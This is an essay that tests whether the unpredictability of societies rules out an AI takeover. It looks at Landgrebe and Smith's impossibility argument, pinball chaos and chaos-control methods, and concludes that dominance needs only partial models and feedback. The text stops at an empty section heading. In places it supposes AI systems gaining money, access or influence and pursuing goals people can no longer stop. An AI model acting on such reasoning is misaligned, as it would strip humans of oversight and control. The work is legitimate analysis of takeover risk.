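# Does taking control of the world require modelling complex systems?

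## The argument from unpredictability and the premise it needs

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which one or more AI systems gain dominance over humanity against its will. *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales 2024) describes it as AI systems actively seizing power and thereby disempowering humanity. Much of the disagreement about how likely this is concerns what future AI systems will be able to do and what goals they will have. A different objection to the possibility of a takeover is that societies and economies are complex systems that nobody can predict, so nobody, however intelligent, could take control of them. Whether this follows depends on how much prediction is needed to take control.

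### Weather, markets and forecasts

A complex system has many interacting parts, and its make-up and rules of behaviour change over time. In a stock market, for example, companies join and go bankrupt, and investors drop methods that stop making money. Forecasts of the market also change it. *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), a survey by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, suggests treating markets as "anti-inductive", because people look for patterns in prices and trade on them, which tends to erase the patterns.

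Chaos is a narrower property, in which tiny differences in a system's starting state grow into large differences later. In pinball, uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold with each bounce, according to the calculation in AI Impacts' *You can't predict a game of pinball*. Chaos can occur even in a system whose rules never change. The weather obeys the same physics every day, but two atmospheres that differ by a slight breeze this morning will have different storms a few weeks from now.

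Chaos therefore limits how far ahead anyone can predict. A system's prediction horizon is the time beyond which a forecast is no better than a guess from long-run averages. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) puts the horizon for weather at about ten days.

Better measurement extends the forecast horizon only slowly. Suppose an error of size e doubles every d days. It reaches size E, at which the forecast is useless, after d × log₂(E/e) days. If d is one day, measuring the starting state a thousand times more precisely adds about ten days, and measuring it a million times more precisely adds about twenty. In the atmosphere the gain is smaller still, because the smallest errors grow fastest. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, cite an estimate that cutting the starting error of current forecasts tenfold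 would extend skilful forecasts in the middle latitudes to only about 15 days.

How far ahead the weather can be predicted is disputed. The traditional limit of two weeks comes from a 1966 report in which errors in an early computer model of the atmosphere doubled every five days. Vonich and Hakim ran GraphCast, a machine-learning weather model, from 732 starting times in 2020. For each one, they adjusted the starting state until the forecast fitted the weather that actually followed, which real forecasters can't do because they don't yet know that weather. Error at ten days fell by 86% on average, and in 61 runs fitted over 32 days, some skill lasted to day 33. The adjusted starting states helped a second model, Pangu-Weather, much less, reducing its error by at most 21%. In a follow-up, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and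 Hakim (2026) accepted an adjustment to the starting state only if it improved both models' forecasts, and the gap between the two models' gains shrank from 64% to 10%. So part of the original improvement probably came from compensating for errors in GraphCast itself. Even if forecasts could be useful for a month, that is a short time for someone planning to run a country.

A model is any representation of a system that yields predictions about it, whether it consists of equations, a neural network or an idea in someone's head. A model can be useful without being complete, and including more detail can even make its predictions worse. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) attributes the skill of AI weather models to training data that leave out small, fast motions of the air, where errors grow quickest. The models learn the average effect of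 those motions on large weather patterns without the error growth. The version of Pangu-Weather that advances in 24-hour steps gives skilful forecasts for 9.3 days, compared with 2.0 days for the version with one-hour steps, which learned from more of the fast motion. The paper also raises the possibility that the missing physics is part of the reason AI weather models struggle to forecast unprecedented extremes.

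Feedback control means acting, measuring the result and correcting, instead of following a fixed plan. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) divide this loop into sensing, decision-making and intervention, and add that the controller needs enough capacity to deal with any obstacles. The controller does not need a forecast that covers the whole project. According to AI Impacts' survey, people can partly control the weather, for instance by seeding clouds, if they adjust what they do every day as the uncertainty grows. A ten-day forecast is more than enough for someone who corrects daily.

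### The argument in three lines

With these terms in place, the objection is short.

1. Nobody can model societies and economies well enough to predict them.
2. Taking control of a system requires a model good enough to predict it.
3. So no AI can take control of society.

The argument is valid, because if taking control requires something nobody can have, then nobody can take control. Anyone who rejects the conclusion therefore has to reject a premise.

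Defenders argue mostly for premise 1. Heninger and Johnson argue from chaos. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues from missing data. The Regulatory Review's *Taking AI Ignorance Seriously* reports that he expects AI to fail at predicting complex systems for the same reason central planners failed, which is that nobody can collect or process enough information. Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith hold that no mathematical model of a system like the human brain can run on a computer, according to the University at Buffalo's *Routledge publishes book by Barry Smith and Jobst Landgrebe*.

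Writers rarely state Premise 2 outright, though The Conversation's *Will AI take over?* comes close. It reports an argument that an unstoppable intelligence would by definition have to predict the future accurately, and that the known limits on weather forecasting mean no AI will outsmart people by planning around very accurate long-range forecasts. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), a reply to Nick Bostrom's case that a superintelligent machine could destroy humanity, makes that outcome depend on an agent's ability to improve its predictions rapidly by modifying itself. Neither passage explains why taking control would require accurate forecasts.

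The premise seems plausible for some imagined takeovers. AI Impacts' survey recounts a story in which an AI confined to a box says something that slightly alters its listener's tone of voice in the next conversation, starting a chain of events that ends with nanofactories killing everyone. Chaos rules out such a plan because it requires prediction far past any horizon. But the survey traces the story to oral tradition and adds that few people's worries rest on it. Bales lists more mundane sources of AI power: large numbers of systems, superior ability in many domains, and positions that people have already given those systems inside armies and economies.

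### What "model" and "control" can mean

Premise 2 contains two words that can each bear more than one meaning, and its plausibility changes with them.

"Model" may mean a full model, which forecasts the whole system in detail for as long as the controller's plans run, or a partial model, which predicts some features of the system for a limited time or within a limited range. Nobody has a full model of a stock market, but any broker has a partial one and can predict that a credible rumour of a company's bankruptcy will push its share price down that day.

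"Control" comes in three grades.

- **Disabling** is the weakest: making a system or an opponent unable to function. Someone who cuts the power to a stock exchange has disabled it.
- **Dominance** is a position in which nobody else can stop or overrule the holder. An authority that can halt trading and expel any member, and that answers to no one, has dominance over the exchange without knowing a single one of tomorrow's prices.
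- **Steering** is the strongest: bringing a whole system to a detailed state chosen in advance and keeping it there. For the exchange, that might mean holding every share at a chosen price for a year.

A takeover, as defined above, means dominance. Disabling rivals still matters to a takeover, because nobody can overrule a party whose rivals have all stopped functioning. Disabling can also do grave harm without a takeover. Chin and colleagues point out that disruption alone can make humans lose control of the things they care about, even if no AI gains control of anything.

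Two meanings of "model" and three of "control" give six versions of premise 2. The table gives a rating for each version before any evidence from actual cases is considered.

| Grade of control | "It requires a full predictive model" | "It requires a partial model" |
|---|---|---|
| Disabling | Implausible. A person can stop a clock without knowing how it keeps time. | Plausible if the disabling is deliberate, though the model may amount to knowing which cable to cut. Accidents need none. |
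| Dominance | Doubtful. The holder must anticipate challengers, which is much less than anticipating everything. | Plausible. The holder must know who could resist, and how. |
| Steering | Plausible where corrections are slow or weak, doubtful where they are quick and strong. | Very plausible. Correcting towards a chosen state takes some idea of what each action does. |

The middle row is the one that matters for a takeover, and the argument has a problem there. If "model" means a full model, premise 1 is very likely true and premise 2 is doubtful. If it means a partial model, premise 2 is plausible, but premise 1 becomes the claim that nobody can predict anything useful about a society. That claim is false, since employers know roughly who will turn up on Monday and shops know to stock up before a holiday. The argument looks strong to a reader who takes "model" to mean a full model in premise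 1 and a partial model in premise 2, but it is then invalid.

Bales finds a similar error in an argument for the opposite view, which uses "power" in two senses. When one party gains illegitimate power *over* another, the other party loses by it. AI systems may well acquire power *to* do many things, but it doesn't follow that humanity must lose.

A defender of the argument from unpredictability can reply that there are many levels of detail between a handful of rules of thumb and a full model, and that dominance over eight billion people may require more detail than anyone can achieve. Heninger and Johnson lend this some support. In simple chaotic systems, the statistics stay predictable even when particular events do not, but in messier systems the statistics themselves drift or depend on how the system started. Human societies are probably among the messier ones. Some social theorists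 go further and claim that an outsider can only perturb a social system, never control it. Chin and colleagues answer that the alternative these theorists recommend, watching how a system operates and shaping its conditions, is very close to control through feedback and incentives. That seems right, but it leaves open how well one must observe the system. Premise 2 then becomes a question of degree, which definitions alone cannot answer.

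### Impossible, harder, or no great advantage

People draw three conclusions from unpredictability, often without distinguishing them: that takeover is impossible, that it is harder than others have assumed, and that greater intelligence gives little advantage in achieving it.

To show that taking control of the world is impossible, the argument needs both premises, and premise 2 must be strong enough to exclude every model that anyone could have. That version proves too much, because neither premise mentions machines, and together they would show that no general or political party has ever taken control of a country. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence*, an essay replying to similar reasoning, points out that replacing "AI" with "humans" in such an argument would show equally well that people cannot plan. One could reply that humans have already found nearly all the usable regularity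 in the world, so a cleverer planner would find little more. The essay answers that anyone who says this must explain why it does not also rule out further human progress, which most people expect to be large.

The conclusion that takeover is harder than assumed requires far less, only that some plans will fail for lack of better forecasts. The case for this is good when a plan depends on simulating a person's brain. According to AI Impacts' survey, where a brain behaves chaotically, even the most accurate copy that physics allows would stop matching the original within about a second. An AI therefore could not try a thousand sentences on a simulated official and pick the one certain to work. Heninger and Johnson infer that precise, long-term control of a person would be harder to get than some people suppose. However, bribes and threats have often worked in the past without any such simulation.

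The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argue that achieving long-term goals depends more on rules of thumb than on detailed prediction, and that humans with narrow AI tools could therefore compete with a superintelligent system. In its survey, AI Impacts agrees that where chaos is strong, each further increase in intelligence helps less. It rejects the rest of the argument because good rules of thumb are hard to find and humans are bad at many things that are not inherently unpredictable. Even if Barak and Edelman are right, an AI system could still take over through numbers, speed or position, much as one human faction can beat another that is at least as clever.

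The cases below come from a chaotic game, mathematics, ecosystems, economies, conquests and coups, long-range strategy, and published takeover scenarios. They include some in which people gained control with a poor model and others in which they lost it because they lacked a better one. A single clear case of dominance without a full model is enough to refute the claim that dominance always requires one. The other evidence is more limited. A failure shows only what control required in that system, and a theorem holds only under its assumptions. A scenario can show which steps depend on forecasts, but not whether those steps would succeed.

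## Landgrebe and Smith's impossibility argument and its critics

The most developed defence of premise 1 comes from Jobst Landgrebe, the founder of an AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith. In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), they argue that no computer will ever match human intelligence. They call the obstacle mathematical, meaning that faster computers and more data will not remove it. Despite the book's title, their argument is about brains rather than ruling the world. They kept the core argument in the second edition (2025) and defended it against newer AI systems in an October 2026 paper, *Why machines will still not rule the world*.

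### The argument about brains

Landgrebe and Smith divide systems into logic systems and complex systems. People can predict a logic system with the equations of physics and the rules of logic, usually because engineers designed it that way. One of their examples is a nuclear reactor that is under control. A complex system is harder to predict because of seven properties, which the philosopher Jonathan Simon lists in *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?* (2024).

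1. It evolves. Elements come and go, boundaries shift, and new kinds of element appear.
2. Its elements interact in ways that depend on what they are, and they can change their function. Masses and velocities are enough to work out how billiard balls collide, but each kind of molecule in a cell plays its own part.
3. All the basic physical forces act in it together, which Landgrebe and Smith call force overlay.
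4. It is non-ergodic. Roughly, averaging over all the states it could be in does not reveal the path it will take.
5. It is driven, because an outside source of energy keeps it from settling down.
6. It depends on context. The border between the system and its surroundings keeps changing, and so does the range of states it can occupy.
7. It is chaotic.

Living things have all seven properties. Landgrebe and Smith hold that any one of them makes a system complex, a criterion that is easy to meet. Three bodies under mutual gravity can behave chaotically, yet Simon points out that NASA has deflected an asteroid 160 metres across by hitting it with a spacecraft seven million miles from Earth. Landgrebe and Smith accept that physicists can treat the solar system as a logic system to a good approximation. So calling a system complex does not by itself show that predictions about it will be too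 poor to use.

The book's central claim is that nobody can build an "adequate and synoptic" model of a complex system. A model is synoptic if people can use it to engineer a system or emulate its behaviour. It is adequate if something built from it would meet every requirement in a stated set. An adequate model may contain errors, provided they don't affect whether those requirements are met.

An artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI that is at least as intelligent as a human, or that copes at least as well with the problems of the human world. Landgrebe and Smith argue that the only way to engineer one is to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software, which requires a mathematical model that predicts the behaviour of the system being emulated. Because the brain is a complex system, they conclude that no such model is possible and that AGI is therefore impossible.

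They support the claim about models with a short general argument and a long survey of methods. The general argument is that anything running on a computer is a process in a logic system, so a program can only model logic systems. Simon objects that this confuses a model with the thing it represents. A weather program is a predictable process in a predictable machine, yet it represents the weather. The survey is more persuasive, and Simon grants for the sake of argument that no known method can model some complex systems. Even a very small nervous system is hard to model. Biologists have mapped all the connections among a roundworm's 302 neurons, but as Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* (2023) notes, nobody could yet model the worm's behaviour.

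### From "no general intelligence" to "never rule"

In the foreword, Landgrebe and Smith quote Elon Musk's warning that AI could become an immortal dictator, and tell their readers to relax. But their argument, if it works, shows only that no machine will be generally intelligent. To conclude that no machine will rule the world, they also need the premise that only a generally intelligent machine could do so.

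Landgrebe and Smith come closest to defending that premise when they discuss the Singularity, a supposed point after which AI development becomes irreversible and uncontrollable. Reaching it would take a machine that can build another machine more intelligent than itself. They argue that this machine would need human help, at least in the early stages, so it would have to persuade people to work with it towards a series of highly complex goals, which only an AGI could do. The skill they describe is persuasion, and none of these steps requires the machine to forecast an economy or a society.

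The book gives those subjects little space of their own. The first edition has a chapter on social and ethical behaviour and a later one on why machines will not master social interaction. The first of these ends with a section on power that fills at most a page. No chapter or section heading concerns economic systems. Simon compares the reasoning to Friedrich Hayek's doubts about central planning, but in the numbered steps of the book's argument, complexity prevents *emulation*, and control does not come up. Anyone who cites the book to show that society is too complex for an AI to control has added premise 2 to its argument.

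That addition is harder to defend because adequacy is defined relative to requirements. A model far too crude for building a brain or simulating a society may be adequate for another purpose. Someone might be able to know enough about millions of people to dominate them even if no model can reproduce what those people do.

### A gamble with a misleading average

In their 2026 paper, Landgrebe and Smith rely mainly on non-ergodicity, which they illustrate with a gamble from the work of Ole Peters. A player bets everything on a fair coin every round. Heads multiplies the player's wealth by 1.5 and tails multiplies it by 0.6. The average of the two factors is 1.05, so the average wealth of a large group of players grows by 5% a round. But a typical player gets about as many heads as tails, and one of each multiplies wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. That is a factor of √0.9, or about 0.949, per round,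 which is a loss of about 5%.

If everyone starts with £100 and plays 100 rounds, the expected average is about £13,150, but the median player ends with 52p. Only about one player in seven finishes ahead, and a few extremely lucky ones account for the high average. In an ergodic process, one player's average over a long career would equal the average across all players. This game is not ergodic, and the average across players is almost no help in predicting what will happen to any one of them.

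Training a machine learning model f means adjusting it until its average error on n known examples, (1/n) × Σ loss(f(xᵢ), yᵢ), is small. This average is a reliable guide to future errors only if future cases come from the same distribution as the examples. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human intelligence and its surroundings keep producing behaviour from outside any earlier distribution, so low error in training does not guarantee low error afterwards.

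Defenders of AI sometimes reply with the universal approximation theorem, which shows that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded domain as closely as one likes. Landgrebe and Smith answer, correctly, that the theorem does not guarantee that training will find the right network. The theorem also applies only to a fixed function, and they doubt that a complex system can be described by one.

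However, the gamble does not show that non-ergodicity makes learning fail. It is non-ergodic even though its odds never change, so a model trained on the first thousand tosses would describe the next thousand equally well. A trained model becomes less accurate when the odds drift, which is a different property from non-ergodicity. Landgrebe and Smith themselves warn that the example does not generalise to real complex systems.

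A small change to the gamble also shows that control doesn't require predicting each outcome. If a player bets only a quarter of their wealth each round, heads multiplies that wealth by 1.125 and tails by 0.9, for a typical gain of about 0.6% a round. The player still can't predict any single toss, but knowing the odds and limiting the stake turns a slide towards zero into slow growth. In an economy the odds would drift, and the player would have to keep re-estimating them. Success wouldn't be guaranteed, but it isn't guaranteed for people who run firms and governments either.

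### Muddling through

Simon finds the following argument in Landgrebe and Smith's earlier work. People already live among complex systems, some of which allow no adequate and synoptic model. People cope with these systems anyway, but a computer could do so only by using such a model. Therefore the brain is not a computer.

Simon objects that "cope" can mean two things, and that the argument fails either way. If it means doing as well as someone with adequate and synoptic models would, then people do not cope. Nobody knows whether it will rain on their street at 3 p.m. a month from now, so travellers pack both an umbrella and suntan lotion. Most investors fail to beat the market. Simon thinks that election winners are generally muddling along too, though they can look like masters of a deep game. If muddling along counts as coping, then people do cope, but a computer doesn't need a full model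 to do the same, because rules of thumb and rough statistics are easy to compute.

The same dilemma applies to premise 2, with "control" in place of "cope". If control means mastering every fluctuation, no government has ever had it. If it means the degree of control that governments do have, rulers have achieved it without being able to forecast the next harvest.

Simon argues that even if there is a limit to how well any computer can cope with the world, some computers might still outperform humans at many of the tasks involved in seeking power. He uses chimpanzees as a comparison. Humans have far more power than chimpanzees, and they gained it without adequate and synoptic models of the world.

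Landgrebe and Smith replied that the coping argument is Simon's own, that their book contains nothing like it, and that they agree it is flawed. This denial is only partly convincing, because their definition of AGI includes coping with the problems of the human world. In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023), the computer scientist William Rapaport, a colleague of Smith's at Buffalo, quotes another passage in which Landgrebe and Smith say that machines are inferior to higher animals because every AI agent must cope with an environment that complex systems generate. This explanation relies on coping, even though they never set it out in Simon's four steps.

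Simon raises a separate objection to the argument that Landgrebe and Smith do accept as theirs, about emulating the brain. Nobody can predict exactly which houses a particular hurricane will hit, but a simulation can produce a storm that behaves as hurricanes generally do. Simon argues that, in the same way, it may be impossible to copy one person's brain closely enough to predict that person's choices, but still possible to build a new human-level intelligence.

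### Whether power requires a will

Landgrebe and Smith replied to the remark about chimpanzees that seeking power requires a will, which chimpanzees have and computers can never have. They make the same argument in an interview, Thomson's *Where this is no will there is no way* (2023), saying that an algorithm cannot want or intend anything and that the will at work in AI belongs to the people who build and use it.

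The reply depends on what a will is. If it is conscious desire, machines may well lack it, but a takeover as defined here is against *humanity's* will and does not require the machine to desire anything. Whether the machine has desires also matters little to the losing side. Landgrebe and Smith deny that AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, knows what it is doing, but they accept that it plays better than people, and it still beat its opponents. A program that selects whichever action best serves its objective will select actions that bring in money, access or influence whenever it calculates that they will serve it.

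If having a will instead means only consistently choosing actions that further some end, then AlphaGo has one, at least when playing Go. Landgrebe and Smith could answer that Go has fixed rules and that no program could choose so well in the open world. That may be true, but it is a claim about ability, which leaves them without a separate objection about the will.

Landgrebe and Smith could also insist that a machine's goals always come from people. But people could give a machine a goal that it then pursues in ways they did not foresee and can no longer stop. Or a group of people could use machines to seize power for themselves, which would not be an AI takeover but would still be dangerous for everyone else.

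The objection does not depend on complexity. If machines cannot seek power because they lack a will, they could not seek it in a completely predictable world either. The objection might be enough to refute the idea of a takeover, but it does not support premise 2.

### How good a model has to be

Rapaport questions the word "impossible". Landgrebe and Smith say they mean impossible for reasons of pure mathematics, as with the halting problem. Mathematicians have proved that no general method can tell whether any given program will eventually stop, because assuming one exists leads to a contradiction. Rapaport finds no comparable proof in the book. He finds evidence that no *known* method can model complex systems, and the opinion of eminent physicists that none ever will. Landgrebe and Smith say that a solution would take discoveries more far-reaching than the differential calculus, to which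 Rapaport replies that our hunter-gatherer ancestors could not have imagined calculus either.

Landgrebe and Smith have since moved some way towards him. In the 2026 paper they say they do not consider a complex system's behaviour uncomputable once someone has the right equations and the starting state. They claim that nobody can obtain these for a brain, which they estimate has roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles in constant exchange with their surroundings. This limit on what people can find out may well be permanent, but it would not stop a machine from reaching intelligence by some route other than copying a brain particle by particle.

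Rapaport also denies that intelligence needs a nearly perfect model. A self-driving car is worth having if it causes fewer serious accidents than human drivers, even without proof that it will cause none. Leaving out detail can also help, as it does in the AI weather models. A balloonist who tried to follow every atom of gas in the balloon would be too distracted to fly it.

Landgrebe and Smith object that they never required perfection. Their definition of adequacy supports this, since it tolerates errors that make no difference to the purpose. But then they have to show, for each purpose, that the unavoidable errors do make a difference. They argue this at length for conversation and for emulating the brain. They would need a different argument for gaining power over people. Rapaport remarks in passing that an AI too limited to understand a pun might still rule the world.

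Ragnar Fjelland, another philosopher, accepts the whole case against AGI but rejects the claim in the book's title. In *Computers will not acquire general intelligence* (2024), he asks whether ruling the world takes general intelligence. With the politicians of the past decade in mind, he says that he cannot exclude rule by idiots. He does not develop the point, but his question challenges the premise that a machine without general intelligence could never rule.

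Fjelland worries that machines may come to rule by changing people, because people lose skills that they stop practising. In 1995 the passenger ship *Royal Majesty* left Bermuda for Boston, and about an hour later its satellite antenna came out of position. The ship drifted off course for about thirty hours before it ran onto a sandbar. The officer on duty trusted the navigation system so much that he did not report failing to see an important buoy. The system had no goal of controlling the ship and no model of the crew. Such dependence bears on dominance even though it is not a takeover, because people who can no longer run a power grid without AI are in a poor position to overrule the AI that runs it.

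### Acting well without a model of the world

Two statements in the 2026 paper matter more for premise 2 than anything the critics say. The first is that partial models of complex systems exist. Landgrebe and Smith give the example of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, which model syntax mostly correctly. They made a similar point in *Why machines do not understand* (2023), where they compared computer modelling of the human mind to weather forecasting. The second is that the human brain can respond adequately, without preparation, to processes that nobody can model mathematically, an ability they call intelligence.

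If so, responding adequately to a process does not require a mathematical model of it. This refutes the version of premise 2 that requires a full model, at least where controlling something means responding well to what it does. The version that requires only a partial model could still be true, but it does not exclude machines, because Landgrebe and Smith agree that machines can have partial models.

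A model of an environment predicts what the environment will do, but a program that acts in it only has to turn observations into actions that work. The governor on a steam engine, which Simon discusses, is a mechanical example. As the engine speeds up, spinning weights swing outwards and reduce the flow of steam, and as it slows down they fall back and let more in. This keeps the speed fairly steady as the load changes, without any forecast of the load. Simon points out that the governor counts as a logic system by Landgrebe and Smith's own standards. So a simple, predictable device can regulate a system despite disturbances that the device cannot predict.

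Landgrebe and Smith blur this distinction when they write that even a perfect simulation of a brain would not be a predictive model of an open environment. They are right, but by their own account the brain has no such model either, and it still copes with open environments. A perfect simulation would presumably act as the brain does.

Landgrebe and Smith's remaining defence is that brains can respond well to a changing society because they are complex systems, and that computers cannot because they are logic systems. This replaces premise 2 with the premise that responding well to a changing society requires something built like a brain. Society's complexity is then no longer the obstacle, since brains deal with it every day, and the argument depends entirely on what programs can do.

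Landgrebe and Smith also assume that engineers must be able to predict a system to build it. Astral Codex Ten's reviewer doubts this, because people routinely build things they do not understand. The reviewer suggests that the book's argument may show that no one can guarantee an intelligent machine is safe, rather than that no one can build one. On that reading, unpredictability gives people more reason to worry about AI.

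### Machines and unfamiliar problems

Landgrebe and Smith argue that programs cannot act well in situations that their training did not cover, and they attribute many high test scores to leaks of the answers into the training data. One example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems on which the best systems scored near 80%. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting its results on the test. It had audited 138 problems that a strong model did not solve consistently, and found material flaws in 59.4% of them. It also found that several leading models could reproduce some of the published solutions. Leading models scored about 23% on a later test, designed to limit such leaks, when it was released. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that this test was also harder, and that a flawed test does not prove that an ability is absent.

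Landgrebe and Smith predict that tests whose material is continually renewed and withheld from training will show that machines cannot cope with sequences absent from their training data.

ARC-AGI-3 is close to the kind of test Landgrebe and Smith describe. It consists of small game-like environments without instructions, so the player has to discover both the rules and the goal. When the ARC Prize Foundation introduced it in *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026), humans could solve every environment and the leading AI models scored under 1%, much as Landgrebe and Smith would expect. In November, a month after their paper, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% on the standard setup. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Zvi Mowshowitz, November 2026) quotes ARC Prize's verification of the 100% score. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz,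 November 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup.

These scores count heavily against the prediction, because a player can't work out the rules of an unfamiliar game by repeating memorised answers. Landgrebe and Smith could reply that developers had eight months to train their models on similar games, and that each game has fixed rules, which makes it a logic system in their terms. The point about fixed rules is a good one, since a society's rules change over time and its members respond to what a new participant does. ARC-AGI-3 shows that machines can learn an unfamiliar system whose rules stay fixed. Whether a controller can also keep up with a changing system depends on how fast the changes come, how quickly the controller can detect and correct for them, and how much control it seeks, and non-ergodicity alone doesn't determine any of these.

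## Pinball and the control of chaotic systems

In 2023 Jeffrey Heninger used pinball to argue that chaos limits intelligence. He calculated for AI Impacts how far ahead anyone could predict the ball's path, and concluded that chaos limits how skilled any player can be. The calculation is sound, but the conclusion about skill does not follow, because someone who can keep acting on a system often needs to predict it only a short way ahead.

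### Twelve bounces

Heninger reduced the game to three disks near the top of the table. Each disk has a radius R of 2 cm, and the gaps L between them are 5 cm. The table has no slope or friction, and the ball loses no speed when it bounces. The player launches the ball and tries to keep it bouncing among the disks as long as possible.

If the ball's path is off by a tiny distance e, the ball strikes the disk at a slightly different point, where the surface faces a slightly different direction. The difference in angle is e/R for a head-on hit and larger for a glancing one. A ball leaves a surface at the same angle at which it arrived, so its direction of travel is off by twice as much, or at least 2e/R. After crossing the gap to the next disk, it is off course by at least 2Le/R, which is 5e with these measurements.

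Each further bounce multiplies the error by at least five. An error of 10⁻¹⁰ metres, about the width of an atom, grows to at least 5¹² × 10⁻¹⁰ metres, or 2.4 cm, after 12 bounces. That is more than the radius of a disk, so a ball heading for the centre of the next disk might miss it. Quantum mechanics rules out a much more precise launch, because fixing the ball's position more tightly makes its velocity less certain. As in weather forecasting, extra precision helps little, since making a launch 100,000 times more accurate adds only about seven predictable bounces.

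Heninger grants that a superintelligent player with better cameras and better-machined parts might predict the eighth bounce better than people can, but says it would meet the same limit soon afterwards. He concludes more generally that anyone who cannot predict what will happen cannot plan a strategy that works consistently well.

### How experts keep the ball in play

Heninger anticipates the objection that, if nobody can predict the ball, it is odd that some people are much better at pinball than others. He answers that professionals mostly keep the ball out of the chaotic parts of the table. They catch it on a flipper and aim for a ramp that scores points and returns the ball to the flippers. In a footnote he calls the result "a pretty boring game", and guesses that designers made some ramps release extra balls to bring the chaos back.

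The essayist Gwern replied that this concession gives up the conclusion. Heninger set out to show a limit on skill, but skill in pinball means scoring, and unpredictability does not stop experts from scoring. According to Gwern, they can play for days without losing a ball, until they get tired. If the calculation had given 120 or 1,200 bounces instead of 12, the experts would play the same way and score just as well. Gwern adds that a player who cared only about the score could also tamper with the machine or pay an expert to play.

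Gwern is right about the scores. In Heninger's model, the player acts only once, at the launch, so success depends entirely on a forecast. A real player acts again every few seconds and has to predict only the next shot.

Part of Heninger's argument still holds. If the only way to reach some goal were to send the ball through 20 bounces off the disks without intervening, no amount of intelligence would help. And where people already know of a safe ramp, a more intelligent player has little to gain. A superintelligent pinball player might be only slightly better than a champion, although it would probably still win the tournament because of that slight edge and its stamina.

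The "proves too much" objection applies to societies as well as to pinball, because people have long ruled countries they could not predict. To rule out a machine taking control, the argument needs the extra premise that taking control of a society, unlike winning at pinball, means going through the unpredictable parts with no chance to correct course. Chaos theory does not supply that premise, and support for it would have to come from studying actual ways of gaining power.

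### Holding a chaotic system steady

Sometimes a controller can also hold a chaotic system in a regular pattern with tiny adjustments, using a method described in *Controlling Chaos* (Ott, Grebogi and Yorke, 1990). A chaotic system typically contains infinitely many repeating patterns. Each is unstable, meaning that a system exactly on the pattern would repeat it forever, but a system slightly off it soon drifts away. The chaotic motion passes close to every pattern from time to time. The controller picks a pattern, waits until the system comes near it, and nudges the system back each time it starts to drift.

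Boccaletti, Grebogi and colleagues (2000), in *The control of chaos*, explain the method with the logistic map, a one-line equation that can serve as a crude model of an animal population:

xₙ₊₁ = r xₙ (1 − xₙ)

Here x is the population as a fraction of its maximum, and r sets how fast it grows. At r = 3.9 the population changes chaotically from one generation to the next. Suppose the controller can change r slightly in each generation. The steps are as follows.

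1. **Find a pattern to hold.** The simplest is a fixed point, a value that the equation maps to itself. It lies at 1 − 1/r, which is about 0.744.
2. **Find out how errors grow there.** Near the fixed point, an error of e becomes (2 − r)e = −1.9e in the next generation. It nearly doubles and changes sides.
3. **Find out what the control does.** Raising r by a small amount Δr raises the next value of x by 0.744 × 0.256 × Δr, or about 0.19Δr.
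4. **Cancel the error.** The two effects add up to zero when 0.19Δr = 1.9e, so the controller should change r by about ten times the current error.
5. **Wait, then repeat.** The controller leaves r alone until x comes close enough for a small change to work. After that it measures x and resets r in every generation.

The table follows the equation from a starting value of 0.75, with and without control.

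| Generation | x without control | x with control | r that the controller sets next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7500 | 0.7500 | 3.9639 |
| 1 | 0.7313 | 0.7432 | 3.8964 |
| 2 | 0.7664 | 0.7436 | 3.9000 |
| 3 | 0.6981 | 0.7436 | 3.9000 |
| 4 | 0.8219 | 0.7436 | 3.9000 |
| 5 | 0.5709 | 0.7436 | 3.9000 |
| 6 | 0.9554 | 0.7436 | 3.9000 |
| 7 | 0.1662 | 0.7436 | 3.9000 |

The largest change to r is 1.6%, and once x has settled the controller has almost nothing left to do.

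Control here needs much less knowledge than forecasting does. If x can be measured only to the nearest thousandth, a forecast is useless after about a dozen generations, but a controller can hold the population near 0.744 indefinitely. Each correction leaves an error of at most about 1.9 × 0.0005, just under a thousandth, and the errors don't build up because every correction starts from a new measurement. The controller's model can also be crude. If it multiplies the error by 6 or 14 instead of 10, x still settles at the fixed point, only more slowly.

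The controller doesn't need the equation either. Ott and his co-authors assume that nobody knows it. The controller records one measurable quantity for a while and looks for moments when the system almost repeats itself. Caltech's lecture notes *Controlling Chaos* describe the next steps. The controller fits a simple linear rule to the system's motion near the chosen pattern, then shifts the control slightly to see how the pattern moves. A single control is typically enough, even if the system can drift off in several directions at once. The result is a partial model that holds only near the chosen pattern and predicts only one step ahead.

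The controller may have to wait a long time before it can act. If r may change by at most 0.05, it has to wait until x is within 0.005 of the fixed point, which takes about a hundred generations. In one-variable systems like this one, according to Boccaletti and colleagues, halving the largest permitted change doubles the average wait. Random disturbances can also knock the system away from the pattern, and then the wait begins again. Shinbrot, Ott and colleagues (1992) found a way to shorten the wait by using the system's sensitivity to direct it towards the target, but this requires a model of more of the system.

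Small pushes also work only for patterns that the system already contains. To hold the population at 0.5, the controller would have to cut r from 3.9 to 2, which is a large change. So chaos control can't steer a system into whatever state the controller chooses.

Experimenters have used chaos control on real objects as well as equations. Boccaletti and colleagues list a magnetic ribbon, lasers, a chemical reaction and a rabbit's heart among the successes. The work on heart muscle shows why the model matters. Electrical pulses at the expected rhythm did not produce a regular beat, but pulses timed from an analysis of earlier beats did. Those pulses were strong enough to force a beat, so this was not control by tiny nudges. As of 2000, controlling patterns in systems that extend through space, such as turbulent fluids, was an open problem.

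### Trading speed for force and foresight

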